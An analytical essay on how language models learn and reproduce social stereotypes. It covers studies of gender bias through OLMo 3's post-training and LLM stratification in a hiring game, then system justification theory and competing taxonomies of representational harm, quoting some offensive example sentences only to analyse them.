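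Later researchers have controlled the training text. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) trained a small model only on novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, then searched its internal activity for themes such as marriage and class. Because the set of novels is small, a researcher can check whether a pattern in the model has a source in them. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained a Dutch version of BERT on a controlled collection of text and examined copies saved at different points in training to see when gender associations appeared and whether the rest of a sentence could override them.

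That study treats bias as a tendency to fall back on learned associations when the context should determine the answer, and it reports that BERT can ignore explicit gender cues. The learning account is concerned with errors of this kind. A model that writes "she" about a nurse of unknown gender is often right, but the same "she" is more likely a mistake if the text has already introduced the nurse as somebody's husband.

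### Following an open model through post-training

Post-training can also change associations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developer released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They asked four successive copies to write short life stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. Another program then classified the main character of each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or neither.

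| Copy of the model | Odds of a female character, relative to the pre-trained copy |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 |
| After training on tasks with checkable results | 3.14 |

If the pre-trained copy made half of its characters women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than labour statistics would predict. But jobs still differed greatly. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. The overall increase in female characters had therefore done little to change which jobs the model associated with women.

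Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2.1 million example answers from the first stage of post-training. Female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men, so neither finding accounts for the shift.

Part of it may come from the prompt, because the pre-trained copy can't follow instructions and needed different wording. The three later copies all got the same prompt, so comparisons among them aren't affected, but their margins of error overlap a good deal. The study also covers only one fairly small model.

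Post-training also had an effect that developers are unlikely to have asked for. When the prompt did state the worker's gender, stories about men became clearly more varied after every stage, while stories about women became only slightly more varied after the first stage and showed no clear gain after the other two.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a study of speech translation, compared the gender that models gave to particular terms with the gender most frequent for each term in the training data. The data leaned masculine overall, but none of the models closely followed it term by term. This doesn't contradict the nurse example, which has only one context and a model free to match it exactly. But word counts alone are a poor guide to a real model's associations.

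*Deep and shallow biases in language models* helps researchers look for causes more precisely. It provides 4,442 sets of open-ended prompts, each built from a real training example. With these, researchers can check whether a bias was present before fine-tuning and inspect the examples connected with it.

### Bias about groups that never existed

In all of these studies, the training text contains something about the groups. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested what happens when the text contains nothing about them. They borrowed a game from psychology in which the player advises the mayor of a fictional city on whom to hire. The residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job comes up, one member of each group applies, and the player picks an applicant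 and learns whether the hire worked out.

The 20 jobs fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors are high in both, lawyers are high in competence only, childcare aides are high in warmth only, and janitors are low in both. The player doesn't know that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

The main measure is the *stratification index* (SI), which shows how far each group ends up in its own type of job:

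SI = average over games of [ H(even split) − average over groups of H(group's jobs) ]

H is entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. For a group whose hires fall into the four job types in proportions p₁ to p₄, it is −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ. An even split gives 2 and a group that gets only one type of job gives 0, so the index runs from 0 (no stratification) to 2 (every group confined to one type of job). For each score, the last column of the table gives an example of how one group's jobs could be divided to produce that score if every group had a similar division.

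| Who assigns the jobs | SI | A division of jobs that gives this score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
| People | 0.84 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Frontier models of 2025 (average) | 1.39 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |

Random choice scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, so chance alone makes the assignments uneven. The figure for people comes from 200 players in the original psychology experiment. Qwen 2.5-72B came closest to people, at 0.89 when it reasoned step by step, and OpenAI's o3 was the most extreme, at 1.83. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku.

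The bias develops because the model doesn't explore. Suppose it happens to pick a Tufa as the first doctor. The hire probably succeeds, since nine in ten do, and that success is evidence for picking a Tufa for the next similar job. That hire probably succeeds too. The model never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well, because it never hires one as a doctor. Any strategy in the game earns 36 points on average, so repeating the choice doesn't lower the expected score, and the score doesn't reveal the bias.

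Prejudice inherited from the training text is an unlikely explanation. The groups are invented, so the text has no stereotypes of them, and the feedback favours no group. The favoured group for each type of job also varied from game to game about as much as it did when people played. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, the assignments were just as stratified but much more alike from game to game, as one would expect if the models were drawing on stereotypes in that text.

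The researchers also checked whether the invented names suggested particular jobs by giving models a single vacancy, without feedback, 400 times. The scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.234, all below the 0.25 for random choice. That threshold is too lenient, because random choice scores much lower over 400 choices than over 40 (about 0.02 if each group comes up equally often). Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest when it answered without reasoning, and its assignments also varied least between games, so it may have associated some names with certain jobs from the start. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clearer example of associations formed during the game, because it scored below 0.04 on the check and still stratified heavily in the game.

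In another version of the experiment, the groups really did differ, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% depending on the job, but the models barely learned which group was best at each one. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

The training text still matters. With 20 jobs in 40 rounds, each job comes up only about twice, so a model can sort groups by type of job only if it already treats jobs such as doctor and professor as similar. Applicants in the game differ only in their group. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education brought most models close to random assignment, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape had less effect. Real employers also see applicants' CVs, so the effect on actual hiring could be much smaller.

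The results also raise doubts about existing tests. Models that did better on BBQ, a widely used question-answering test of bias, stratified more in the game. Their greater fairness on BBQ may not be the cause, since newer models are better at many things, including finding a strategy that works and sticking to it. But a high BBQ score evidently doesn't prevent stratification. According to *StereoTales*, a Claude Opus model has reached 99.7% on BBQ, so the test can do little to distinguish the best models.

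The experiment supports the learning account by showing that unequal treatment can arise without ill will. It also complicates the account, which attributes associations to human writing. Here the model came to associate a group with a job through its own earlier decisions, so cleaning up the training text would not have removed the association.

### Is "incidental" the right word?

People who call stereotypes an incidental result of training usually mean that nobody intended them, which seems mostly true. The training loss has no term for prejudice, and no one set out to make the models keep the Weki out of medicine. But "incidental" can also suggest that nobody could have foreseen the problem, or that nobody's choices led to it, and both claims are much harder to defend.

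Johnson cites an early warning, a 1988 report on a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Its programmer had carefully studied how the staff chose students, and the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues found human-like biases in a program trained on 840 billion words from the internet. The unexplained shift in OLMo 3 shows that developers who train a model on web text can't predict every association it will learn, but they can be nearly certain that some will be stereotyped.

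People make choices at every stage of building a language model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that developers decide what data to collect, how to process it, what the training should aim for and how to test the result. Data labellers make judgements too, but a client or project manager often decides which values those judgements should follow. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values also enter through choices in the design of the program, not only through the data and the final decisions. The temperature setting is a small example of such a design choice.

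There is a serious counterargument, much of it also from Johnson. Any system that learns from limited evidence needs assumptions. A robot that navigates by camera has to make assumptions, such as that light comes from above, to work out the layout of a room from a flat image. A program built to predict what happens in an unjust society will likewise pick up patterns that injustice has produced.

Removing those patterns is difficult because of what Johnson calls the *Proxy Problem*. If a bank stops its program from using race, the program can still use postcodes, which often indicate race. Blocking every substitute may make the program less accurate.

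*Algorithmic Bias* gives the example of a philosophy department that hides applicants' names and judges the applicants by their publications. Women make up about 25% of philosophy faculty but write only 14–16% of published papers, so this seemingly neutral criterion puts them at a disadvantage. Dropping it would remove one of the usual signs of a good candidate. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

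This is a good reason not to blame developers for every association that remains, but a weaker reason to excuse what they do with a model they know is skewed. The model is pushed to copy society because someone chose to train it to predict society. Reducing these associations also conflicts with accuracy mainly when the model makes predictions about real people. A fictional nurse has no true gender for the model to get wrong, so a developer who wants more male nurses in fiction gives up very little accuracy.

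Johnson leaves open whether moral responsibility gives us grounds to treat human and machine biases differently. The responsibility of the people who build and use the machines is easier to judge, because ordinary morality already covers foreseeable side effects. A factory owner who lets dye run into a river doesn't mean to kill the fish, but is still responsible if he knew the danger and could afford a filter. How responsible a developer is likewise depends on what the developer knew, what a remedy would have cost and who else had control.

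Wu and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy in the hiring game. Telling models to be fair helped only sometimes. Adding a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the player hired from the same group for the same type of job, brought every model except Gemini below the score for random choice. The drawback is that the bonus penalises some correct choices when groups really do differ in their success rates. Whoever writes the instructions has to decide whether to accept that drawback, and they are making that decision even if they just leave the bonus out.

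## How stereotypes can justify a group's low position

The models in the hiring game sorted four invented groups into different kinds of job without giving a reason. When people see a similar arrangement, they often supply a reason themselves. According to the justification account, people first infer a trait that seems to explain a group's position, then accept the position because of that trait.

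Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people infer a group's traits from its social position. There is weaker evidence for the step the account depends on most, that believing in those traits leads people to accept the group's low position.

### From a position to a trait

Jost and Banaji (1994), in *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, based part of their argument on experiments by Hoffman and Hurst (1990). Hoffman and Hurst told people about two groups on another planet, the Orinthians, who raised children, and the Ackmians, who worked in the city, and asked what each group was like. People judged the child raisers to be more patient, kind and understanding, and the city workers to be self-confident and forceful. In a second experiment, where the roles were business and academic work, people described the business group as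 extraverted and ambitious and the academic group as introverted and intellectual.

The participants had never met an Orinthian and had no mistreatment of Orinthians to excuse. They stereotyped more when Hoffman and Hurst first asked them to explain why the groups did different work. This suggests that they assigned the traits partly to explain the division of work, and not only because they pictured a typical child raiser.

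In *Exposure to Benevolent Sexism and Complementary Gender Stereotypes* (2005), Jost and Kay pointed out a weakness in the design. Raising children and working in the city resemble the traditional roles of women and men, so people may have applied gender stereotypes they already held. This is less of a problem for the second experiment, though most people also already have ideas about professors.

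In *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men*, Eagly and Steffen (1984) had people rate men and women described in different roles. People rated male homemakers as just as "communal" (selfless and concerned with others) as female homemakers, and more communal than women whose occupation they didn't know. They rated employed women as more "agentic" (self-assertive and keen to master things) than employed men. Such large shifts with role suggest that these traits aren't a fixed part of people's idea of each sex.

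Looking after children all day is some evidence that a person is patient, but weaker evidence if the person had no say in the role. In a 1977 study, Ross and colleagues randomly assigned people to ask or answer general-knowledge questions in a quiz. The contestants had a much harder task, and everyone knew the roles had been assigned by chance. Contestants and observers still judged the questioners to be more knowledgeable. Contestants also rated their own knowledge lower than questioners rated theirs, so the people in the worse position accepted that they had the trait that seemed to explain it.

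### Whose position does a stereotype defend?

In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann suggested that people hold on to stereotypes partly because stereotypes help justify their own place in society. Consistent with this, a 1975 book by Ashmore and McConahay reported that better-off people were more likely to stereotype the poor as lazy.

The psychologist Henri Tajfel applied the idea to groups rather than individuals. In work published in 1981, he argued that stereotypes help a group explain events, set itself apart from other groups, and justify what it has done or plans to do to them. Soldiers who call the enemy "savages" are an extreme case. Tajfel's version explains how people can stereotype a group they have never met, since they may be defending what others in their own group have done.

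Jost and Banaji argued that two facts remained unexplained by the idea that stereotypes serve only the people who hold them or those people's group. If that idea were right, stereotypes should vary much more with the holder's position. First, members of low-status groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves, as when women in a 1972 study described women as irrational and passive. Second, groups with conflicting interests tend to hold the same stereotypes. A 1982 study by Triandis and colleagues, for example, found that white, Black and Hispanic Americans did not differ in their stereotypes of one another.

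Jost and Banaji therefore proposed a third function, *system justification*, the process by which people come to see existing social arrangements as legitimate, even when doing so harms them and their group. They used the Marxist term "false consciousness" for beliefs that go against a person's own interests and help keep that person at a disadvantage. Jost later described one of the theory's starting points: people, including those who lose most from inequality, accept it as long as they see it as fair and legitimate.

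The evidence Jost and Banaji reviewed is suggestive but open to other readings. Students at Manchester University rated the typical Oxford student as more hard-working and intellectually minded than the typical Manchester student, but rated their own group as more practical, easygoing and aware of trends in music and fashion. This looks like ordinary group pride. Jost and Banaji suggested that it may also support the hierarchy, because a group seen as easygoing and interested in music seems content with a lower position.

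Jost reorganised the studies in a review of 77 laboratory tests and found that 85% of low-status groups rated the higher-status group more favourably on traits, while no high-status group favoured the lower one. But among groups that existed outside the laboratory, people generally favoured their own. Jost suggested that members of real groups may be giving the answers they think others want to hear. That may be true, but the exception is serious because the theory is supposed to explain real groups.

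### Controlling images and ways of speaking

Sociologists and linguists have described the same ways of justifying a low position in the history of particular groups. Patricia Hill Collins, whose phrase "ideological justification" is useful to the justification account, wrote in *Black Feminist Thought* about *controlling images* of Black women. Blodgett and colleagues say that literature, news media and television pass these images on.

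One of these images is the "mammy", the loyal servant who loves the white family she works for. Collins argued that it justified the exploitation of enslaved women in white households, and later helped to explain why Black women's work so often remained domestic service. The servant's supposed devotion makes her position look like a vocation. Another image is the "matriarch", the overbearing mother whose failings supposedly account for her children's poverty. It directs attention to how she raised them and away from wages and schools. Although the mammy is an affectionate image and the matriarch a hostile one, both make a woman's low position look like the result of her character.

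This historical interpretation can show that the image accompanied the arrangement and offered an excuse for it, but not how much sooner Black women would have found other work without the image.

Beliefs about how people speak can also justify a group's low position. Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores (2017), in *Unsettling race and language*, argued that portraying the speech of colonised peoples as deficient helped to justify European colonialism, and that similar beliefs still support racial hierarchies. Blodgett and colleagues quote the modern version, in which non-white speakers supposedly lack the language "required for complex thinking processes and successful engagement in the global economy". To people who believe this, a group's poor jobs seem to result from the way its members speak, and correcting the speakers seems the obvious remedy.

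Rosa and Flores doubt that this remedy can work. They argue that listeners may hear a racialised speaker as deficient even when the speaker uses the same forms as a white speaker. If so, listeners judge the speech poorly partly because they have a low opinion of the people who speak it.

Language ideology is harder to find in a model's output than a stereotyped trait. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to make a letter in African-American English sound more intelligent, and it returns the same letter in standard English with no comment. The reply implies that the first version sounded less intelligent, even though it doesn't mention any group or attribute any trait to anyone.

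### Praise that keeps people in their place

If stereotypes only insulted people, the people they describe would have every reason to reject them. Praise is easier to accept. Jost and Kay describe three ways in which favourable stereotypes of women can support an unequal arrangement, taking the first two from the sociologist Mary Jackman:

- The praise makes the group seem suited to its role. If women are naturally caring, it seems sensible for them to do the caring.
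- It wins the group's cooperation by offering respect for work that brings little power.
- It makes the whole arrangement look balanced, because each group appears to have advantages that the other lacks.

The third is Jost and Kay's main addition, though they trace it to a 1970 essay by Sandra and Daryl Bem, who called the idea "complementary but equal". It also applies to class. *Complementary Justice* (Kay and Jost, 2003) reports four experiments on stereotypes of rich and poor people. In the first, people who read examples of someone poor but happy or rich but miserable supported the existing system more than people who read examples without this balance. The happy poor person makes poverty seem less harmful, so there seems to be less need to change anything.

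For example, an employer who says that care workers do the job for love makes a low wage easier to defend, even if the employer means it as a compliment and is right about some of them.

### Accurate statements with the wrong explanation

The quiz experiment shows how an accurate observation can lead to a wrong explanation. Observers saw that contestants couldn't answer many of the questions, and wrongly treated this as evidence of how much the contestants knew, even though the questioners' role let them hide their own ignorance.

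In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2011), the philosopher Sally Haslanger finds a similar problem in the grammar of ordinary sentences such as "women are submissive". If women in some society do usually defer to men, the sentence fits the facts, but it also suggests that they defer because of what women are like, and it leaves out what happens to those who refuse. If nobody objects, the people in the conversation may start to take that explanation for granted. Haslanger proposes challenging the suggestion, since disputing the statistics would miss the problem.

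Stereotypes can also help to create the facts that seem to confirm them. Jost and Banaji cite a 1974 study in which white interviewers' expectations of Black job applicants led the applicants to behave nervously and perform poorly. In a 1982 experiment by Skrypnek and Snyder, women whose partners thought they were working with a man tended to choose tasks such as fixing a light switch, while women whose partners knew they were working with a woman tended to choose tasks such as decorating a birthday cake. Someone who recorded only these choices would have had accurate evidence for a gender stereotype, even though the stereotype had helped to produce the choices.

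### Do stereotypes make people more accepting?

Jost and Kay noticed that earlier researchers had mostly inferred the justifying effect from the content of stereotypes. For example, they reasoned that the stereotype of women as warm must help to justify unpaid care, because it makes women seem suited to it. In three experiments, Jost and Kay were the first to show people a gender stereotype and then measure whether they became more satisfied with the system.

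In the first study, the researchers recruited 100 people on and around the Stanford campus and gave them what looked like two unrelated questionnaires. The first questionnaire asked one group whether five communal traits, such as "considerate" and "warm", applied more to women or to men. A second group judged five agentic traits, such as "ambitious" and "competent", a third judged both sets, and a control group judged neither. The second questionnaire asked everyone how much they agreed with statements such as "In general, relations between men and women are fair".

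Women who had judged the communal traits, with or without the agentic ones, were more satisfied with gender relations than the other women, and about as satisfied as the men. Men's answers hardly depended on what they had read. People's satisfaction was unrelated to how strongly they agreed with the stereotype, so being reminded of it seemed to matter more than believing it.

In the second experiment, 215 students answered questions about American society in general. One group read "benevolent" sexist statements, for example that women are purer or more refined than men. A second read hostile ones, for example that women exaggerate their problems at work, and a third read a mixture of the two. A fourth read praise outside the usual stereotype, such as that women are more realistic, and a fifth read no statements. Half of the readers said whether they agreed with the statements and the other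 half only rated how clearly they were worded, but the results were the same either way.

In the third experiment, Jost and Kay approached 64 adults in public places in Colorado and Manitoba. Some read that research had shown women to be better managers because of their interpersonal skills, which reversed the usual order of status. The rest read that men were better because they solve problems independently. Everyone then rated the wording of statements about either men's assertiveness or women's warmth. Support for the system was higher when these statements credited a strength to the sex that the passage had described as worse at managing.

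| Experiment | People compared | Mean support after the key stereotype | Mean support in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gender relations | Women | 4.61 | 3.73 |
| 2. American society | Women | 5.14 | 3.88 |
| 3. Society in general | Women and men | 4.92 | 4.25 |

All three used nine-point scales. The justification account predicts this pattern, and random assignment makes it better evidence than a correlation between sexist and political beliefs would be. But each result has a weakness.

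The gap in the first experiment is more than one standard deviation, which is remarkably large for answering a few questions about traits. But the experiment included only 49 women, and small samples often exaggerate effects. In the second experiment, the only significant difference among the women was between those who read benevolent statements and those who read the unusual praise. The benevolent group did not differ significantly from women who read nothing, so the stereotype may have raised support, the unusual praise may have lowered it, or both. In the third, the effect was clear when women were supposedly the better managers (5.05 against 4.20), but not significant when men were supposedly better, which is the more familiar situation (4.80 against 4.29).

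The experiments also measured answers given shortly after reading, so they don't show whether the reading changed what people thought a week later, how they voted, or whether they asked for higher pay when they had the chance.

Calogero and Jost, in *Self-Subjugation Among Women*, found that benevolent and complementary sexism, but not hostile sexism, increased body shame and the tendency to monitor one's own appearance in women but not in men. By contrast, PsyPost reported on experiments, the first with 115 people, in which women showed less unconscious gender stereotyping after reminders of sexist beliefs. These findings don't strictly conflict, because neither team measured satisfaction with the system, but the second does suggest that a stereotype can make readers wary.

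### The dispute over system justification theory

Jost and Banaji's theory grew into a large research programme, but some of its best-known claims have done badly when other researchers retested them. One is that people defend their society more strongly when they feel it is under threat. In 2005 Kay and colleagues reported that threatened people judged the disadvantaged more harshly on traits that seem to explain their position, and more kindly on traits that don't. FORRT's entry on *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, two preregistered experiments in Japan published in 2026. Neither found the predicted effects. Kakimoto (2025) had already found in two studies that threat had no effect on how people evaluated the poor.

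Another study, *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality*, tested whether threat makes women who fit benevolent sexist ideals more attractive. FORRT lists two failed replications, one from a large 2015 project on the reliability of psychology and one from a 2023 collection of student replications.

The theory's most surprising claim was that the people at the bottom may sometimes defend the system more than anyone else. Brandt tested this in 2013 with data from many countries and from many years in the United States. According to FORRT's entry on *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, the average effect was usually close to zero or in the opposite direction, and Brandt concluded that the effect was "not a robust phenomenon".

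These results weaken the justification account less than they weaken the theory. The account requires only that stereotypes make some people more willing to accept a hierarchy, and it may be enough if those people are the ones with power. It doesn't require people to have a special motive to defend their society, or the poor to defend it most. In the first two of Jost and Kay's experiments, men were more satisfied than women, which fits Brandt's finding. Social dominance theory, a rival theory developed by Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto, also describes stereotypes as "legitimizing myths" but explains their origin differently.

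The failed replications make the experiments on complementary stereotypes less convincing, though they are not direct evidence against them. The threat studies tested whether worry about society changes stereotypes, while Jost and Kay tested whether stereotypes change opinions of society. But much of the work came from the same small group of researchers and relied on brief reading tasks followed by questionnaires. It would be unwise to put much weight on the effect sizes in the table until another team repeats those experiments with larger samples.

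### Objections to the account

Evidence that a stereotype serves a hierarchy doesn't show that it exists for that reason. Jost and Kay acknowledge that their data don't suggest that stereotypes arise mainly because they can win loyalty to the system. But the justification account is about harm, which depends on a stereotype's effects rather than its origin.

W. W. Norton's *The Effects of Stereotypes and Prejudice on the Individual*, a textbook chapter, describes nineteenth-century cartoons that drew the Irish like apes and job advertisements that told them not to apply. Irish Americans' lives improved over time, and the old stereotypes largely disappeared only around the election of John F. Kennedy in 1960. This suggests that stereotypes follow a group's position, as Eagly and Steffen would expect, and that they can't keep a group in a low position forever. The stereotypes might still have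 delayed the improvement by decades, but one group's history can't settle that, because nobody knows how the Irish would have fared without them.

A critic may also accept everything so far but argue that a chatbot repeating a stereotype makes no difference, because people have already heard that women are caring and men are ambitious. Jost and Kay's first experiment partly supports this objection. Reminding people of the stereotype that men are more ambitious and competent had no effect, and the researchers suggested that people already took it for granted.

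Familiar stereotypes can still influence people when something brings them to mind, as the communal traits seem to have done. On this view, the main effect of stereotyped text is to keep an old belief active. This is a better reply than the usual one, that a popular chatbot produces far more than one instance, because the number of instances doesn't matter if repetition no longer affects readers.

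Small, constant features of language seem able to change who comes to mind. In 2016 Yale University changed the title of one of its leadership roles from "master" to "head". In 2015, 77% of students who imagined a typical master gave the person a man's name, and in 2018, 56% did so for a typical head. These were different students, three years apart, and picturing a man in a job is not the same as thinking that men deserve it. Still, the result counts against the view that people are too used to a word for it to matter.

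Others worry that the account would count almost anything as harmful, since novels contain bigots, historians quote slave owners, and newspapers report which neighbourhoods have the most crime. But the account covers only unjust hierarchies, so "surgeons earn more because they train for years" needn't count. It also covers only reasons that a text offers as true, which excludes a slave owner's excuse that a historian quotes in order to expose it.

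The justification account requires someone to decide which hierarchies are unjust, and people disagree about that. Jost and Banaji's term "false consciousness" has the same difficulty, because a researcher who uses it claims to know a group's interests better than some of its members do. A woman who values being at home with her children may have thought about it carefully. The learning account requires moral judgements too, since not every difference in treatment is unfair, but people agree more readily about a rejected job application than about the meaning of a story. The justification account also doesn't measure how serious a harm is, so its supporters can accept that one condescending story is harmful and still think a company should put most of its effort elsewhere.

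A stereotype can justify a group's low position even when its source, such as a language model, has no social position to defend. Lippmann's and Tajfel's accounts depend on people who benefit from the stereotype or belong to a group that does, but system justification doesn't. Jost and Banaji wrote that people attribute traits to roles through "information processing in an ideological environment" and not from individual motives. Hoffman and Hurst's participants had nothing to gain from the child-raising arrangements on another planet, yet they produced traits that made those arrangements look sensible.

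Text can spread an ideology even when no one is trying to promote it. An old schoolbook can lead children to believe that some peoples are born to serve, long after its author has died and even if the teacher has never thought about the lesson. A language model trained on many such books can write similar passages without wanting any group to serve another.

This reply depends on how readers react to a machine's explanation. Some may trust it more than a person's because they think a machine has no side to take. Others may dismiss it because software has no experience of cleaning offices or of the people who do. System justification theory concerns what people do with an explanation they have accepted, and it doesn't predict which reaction will be more common.

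## Whether the harm lies in the text, the reader or society

Before measuring the harm of stereotyped text, a researcher has to decide where the harm occurs. If it lies in the text, reading a model's output is enough to find it. If it lies in people's minds, the researcher has to study readers. If it lies in a group's position in society, a change in readers' minds is only part of the evidence.

Corvi and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal. They object that researchers use "harm" both for what a system does and for the consequences, which makes test scores hard to interpret. They use a theory from the philosophy of language to separate the two.

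### Words, acts and effects

Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), treats speaking as a way of doing things. Corvi and colleagues explain it with the question "Can you pass the salt?"

- The *locutionary act* is uttering those words in that order.
- The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does by uttering them, in this case making a request.
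- The *illocutionary effect* follows from the act as a matter of language: the hearer now has a request to answer.
- The *perlocutionary effects* are what happens in the world as a result. The hearer may pass the salt, throw it or pass the pepper.

A request guarantees the illocutionary effect, but it doesn't guarantee any salt.

In this scheme, stereotyping is an illocutionary act, and a representational harm is one of its perlocutionary effects, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues also separate first-order effects, which occur when the system generates the output, from second-order effects, which occur later. Changes in readers' beliefs or feelings can be either. They count entrenchment as first-order, arguing that producing a representation that involves a harmful hierarchy already strengthens that hierarchy.

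They describe allocative harm in similar terms. A system that influences who gets a job or a loan *enacts* a hierarchy, because it helps hand out opportunities. Roughly, the learning account is mostly about enactment and the justification account is about entrenchment.

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

The definitions of the three harmful acts rely on two ideas from linguistic anthropology. The first, similarity and difference, concerns whether a text makes people look alike or unlike. The second, authenticity, concerns whether the text treats a trait as a sign that someone really belongs to a group. The examples below come from ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written sentences meant to train programs that detect subtle abuse.

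| Act | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Makes a group's members look alike and unlike others, and treats the trait as a sign of belonging | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Lowers a group by making it look different, without treating the trait as a sign of belonging | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
| Erasure | Hides differences that matter, for instance by denying that a group exists | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

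Corvi and colleagues divide these acts into several dozen narrower patterns. Demeaning includes comparing a group to children and praising it in a way that reduces it to one admirable trait, such as bravery. Erasure includes playing down past persecution and blaming victims for their circumstances.

The distinction between stereotyping and demeaning is hard to apply. Someone who calls bisexual people "messed up" may well think this is typical of real bisexuals, which would make the second example a stereotype too. The researchers expect their scheme to reduce disagreement among the people who label outputs, but they haven't tested it with them.

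### Maria and Sally

Sentence A was "Maria was the office cleaner." Sentence B added that the job suited her "because her people had always been better with their hands than with books."

The closest published example to sentence A is "Sally is terrible at math", from the guidelines for FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and machine responses that people labelled for stereotyping and demeaning content. Under those guidelines, the sentence is somewhat stereotyping because readers may assume that Sally is a woman. Corvi and colleagues disagree because the sentence doesn't mention Sally's gender, Sally could be a dog or a computer program, and the sentence may only be reporting how she does at maths. They conclude that, at most, it harms Sally as an individual. By the same reasoning, sentence A isn't a stereotyping act, and it doesn't even criticise Maria.

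Sentence B meets the definition. It describes "her people" as alike, sets them apart from people who are good with books, and implies that Maria has the trait because she is one of them.

Corvi and colleagues also list five ways a text can entrench a hierarchy. It can *activate* the hierarchy by bringing it to mind, *assert* that the ranking is right, *justify* it with a reason, *enforce* it by encouraging people to act on it, or *restructure* it, for instance by denying that one of the groups exists. Activation is required but is not enough on its own, so a sentence reporting that gay people may face discrimination at work entrenches nothing. Sentence B both activates the hierarchy and justifies it, which is why it is wrong according to the justification account.

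Their own example of justifying is "Gay people are weird". Unlike sentence B, it has no "because", so readers have to connect weirdness with low status themselves. If that counts as justifying, so does almost any unflattering generalisation about a low-status group, and the category is no longer limited to texts that explain a group's position.

The scheme works less well for the thousand stories in which Maria is usually the cleaner, because it examines outputs one at a time and each story could pass. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside patterns across many outputs and that the scheme would need some adaptation to cover them.

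### Harm in thoughts and feelings

Chien and Danks place the harm in people's minds. In a brief survey of earlier definitions, they found that nearly all relied on observable behaviour, such as demeaning language or discrimination. They argue that representational harm is a damaging change in how people think or feel about a group, including their own, and that behaviour is only "diagnostic" of it, as a cough is of an infection. Under this definition, a boy who stops considering nursing because people question male nurses' masculinity has been harmed, even if he never mentions it to anyone.

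Psychologists already have questionnaires for many such changes. Chien and Danks suggest the Decision Regret Scale for people who have considered too few options, the Social Phobia Inventory for fear of confirming a stereotype, and the Perceived Cohesion Scale for conflict within a group. In their case study, a user chats with a language model about football, and the model's answers are informative but biased. Nobody loses a job or a loan because of the answers, but they could affect a player's confidence. One measure Chien and Danks propose is a four-question scale of perceived competence.

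They acknowledge practical problems. A company that surveyed users after every conversation would annoy them, and those who answered might not be typical, so it would often have to rely on changes in behaviour instead. Those changes would be treated as evidence of harm rather than as the harm itself. The size of a harm also depends on whom the researcher counts. A tiny drop in each woman's willingness to apply for a job may be trivial for her but serious across a whole profession. Group figures may also fail to show that one person was badly discouraged.

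The proposal calls for the evidence that the justification account most needs, but many of the suggested scales would not detect it well. In Jost and Kay's first experiment, women who had just considered stereotypes of female warmth were more satisfied with gender relations. One of the suggested measures, a questionnaire about enjoyment and life satisfaction, might record that as an improvement. The definition does include changes in beliefs and judgements, so adding questions about whether people think the arrangement is fair would fix this.

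Those questions should also go to people outside the group. If a manager reads sentence B and decides not to train Maria for a better job, the change in the manager's mind harms Maria.

Corvi and colleagues reply that Chien and Danks's work complements theirs, because it catalogues perlocutionary effects while they catalogue acts. That describes the two lists fairly, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about when harm occurs. Chien and Danks hold that sentence B has done no representational harm until it changes how someone thinks or feels.

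### Harm to a group's standing

In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied programs that label photographs. They argue that representational harms affect a group's standing in society, and therefore all its members, not just particular people. Labels can affect a group's standing because people read them, for instance in photo searches or in descriptions for blind users, and they influence what readers notice and believe.

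The researchers identify four types of harm:

- *Reifying* a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, as when a program sorts every face into one of two genders.
- *Stereotyping* includes labelling female doctors as nurses.
- *Demeaning* includes applying the label "costume" to a religious group's wedding clothes.
- *Erasing* includes failing to apply the label "person" to people in hijabs, or describing a march of women suffragists only as people walking in a street.

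In their view, denying people the chance to identify themselves is a separate harm to individuals, and it can lead to the other four when it forms a pattern. Corvi and colleagues reverse the order, regarding both this denial and reification as consequences of what a system does, not as kinds of behaviour. The dispute affects how researchers count, because if every stereotyping label also reifies the group, a tally that lists stereotyping and reification separately counts the same label twice.

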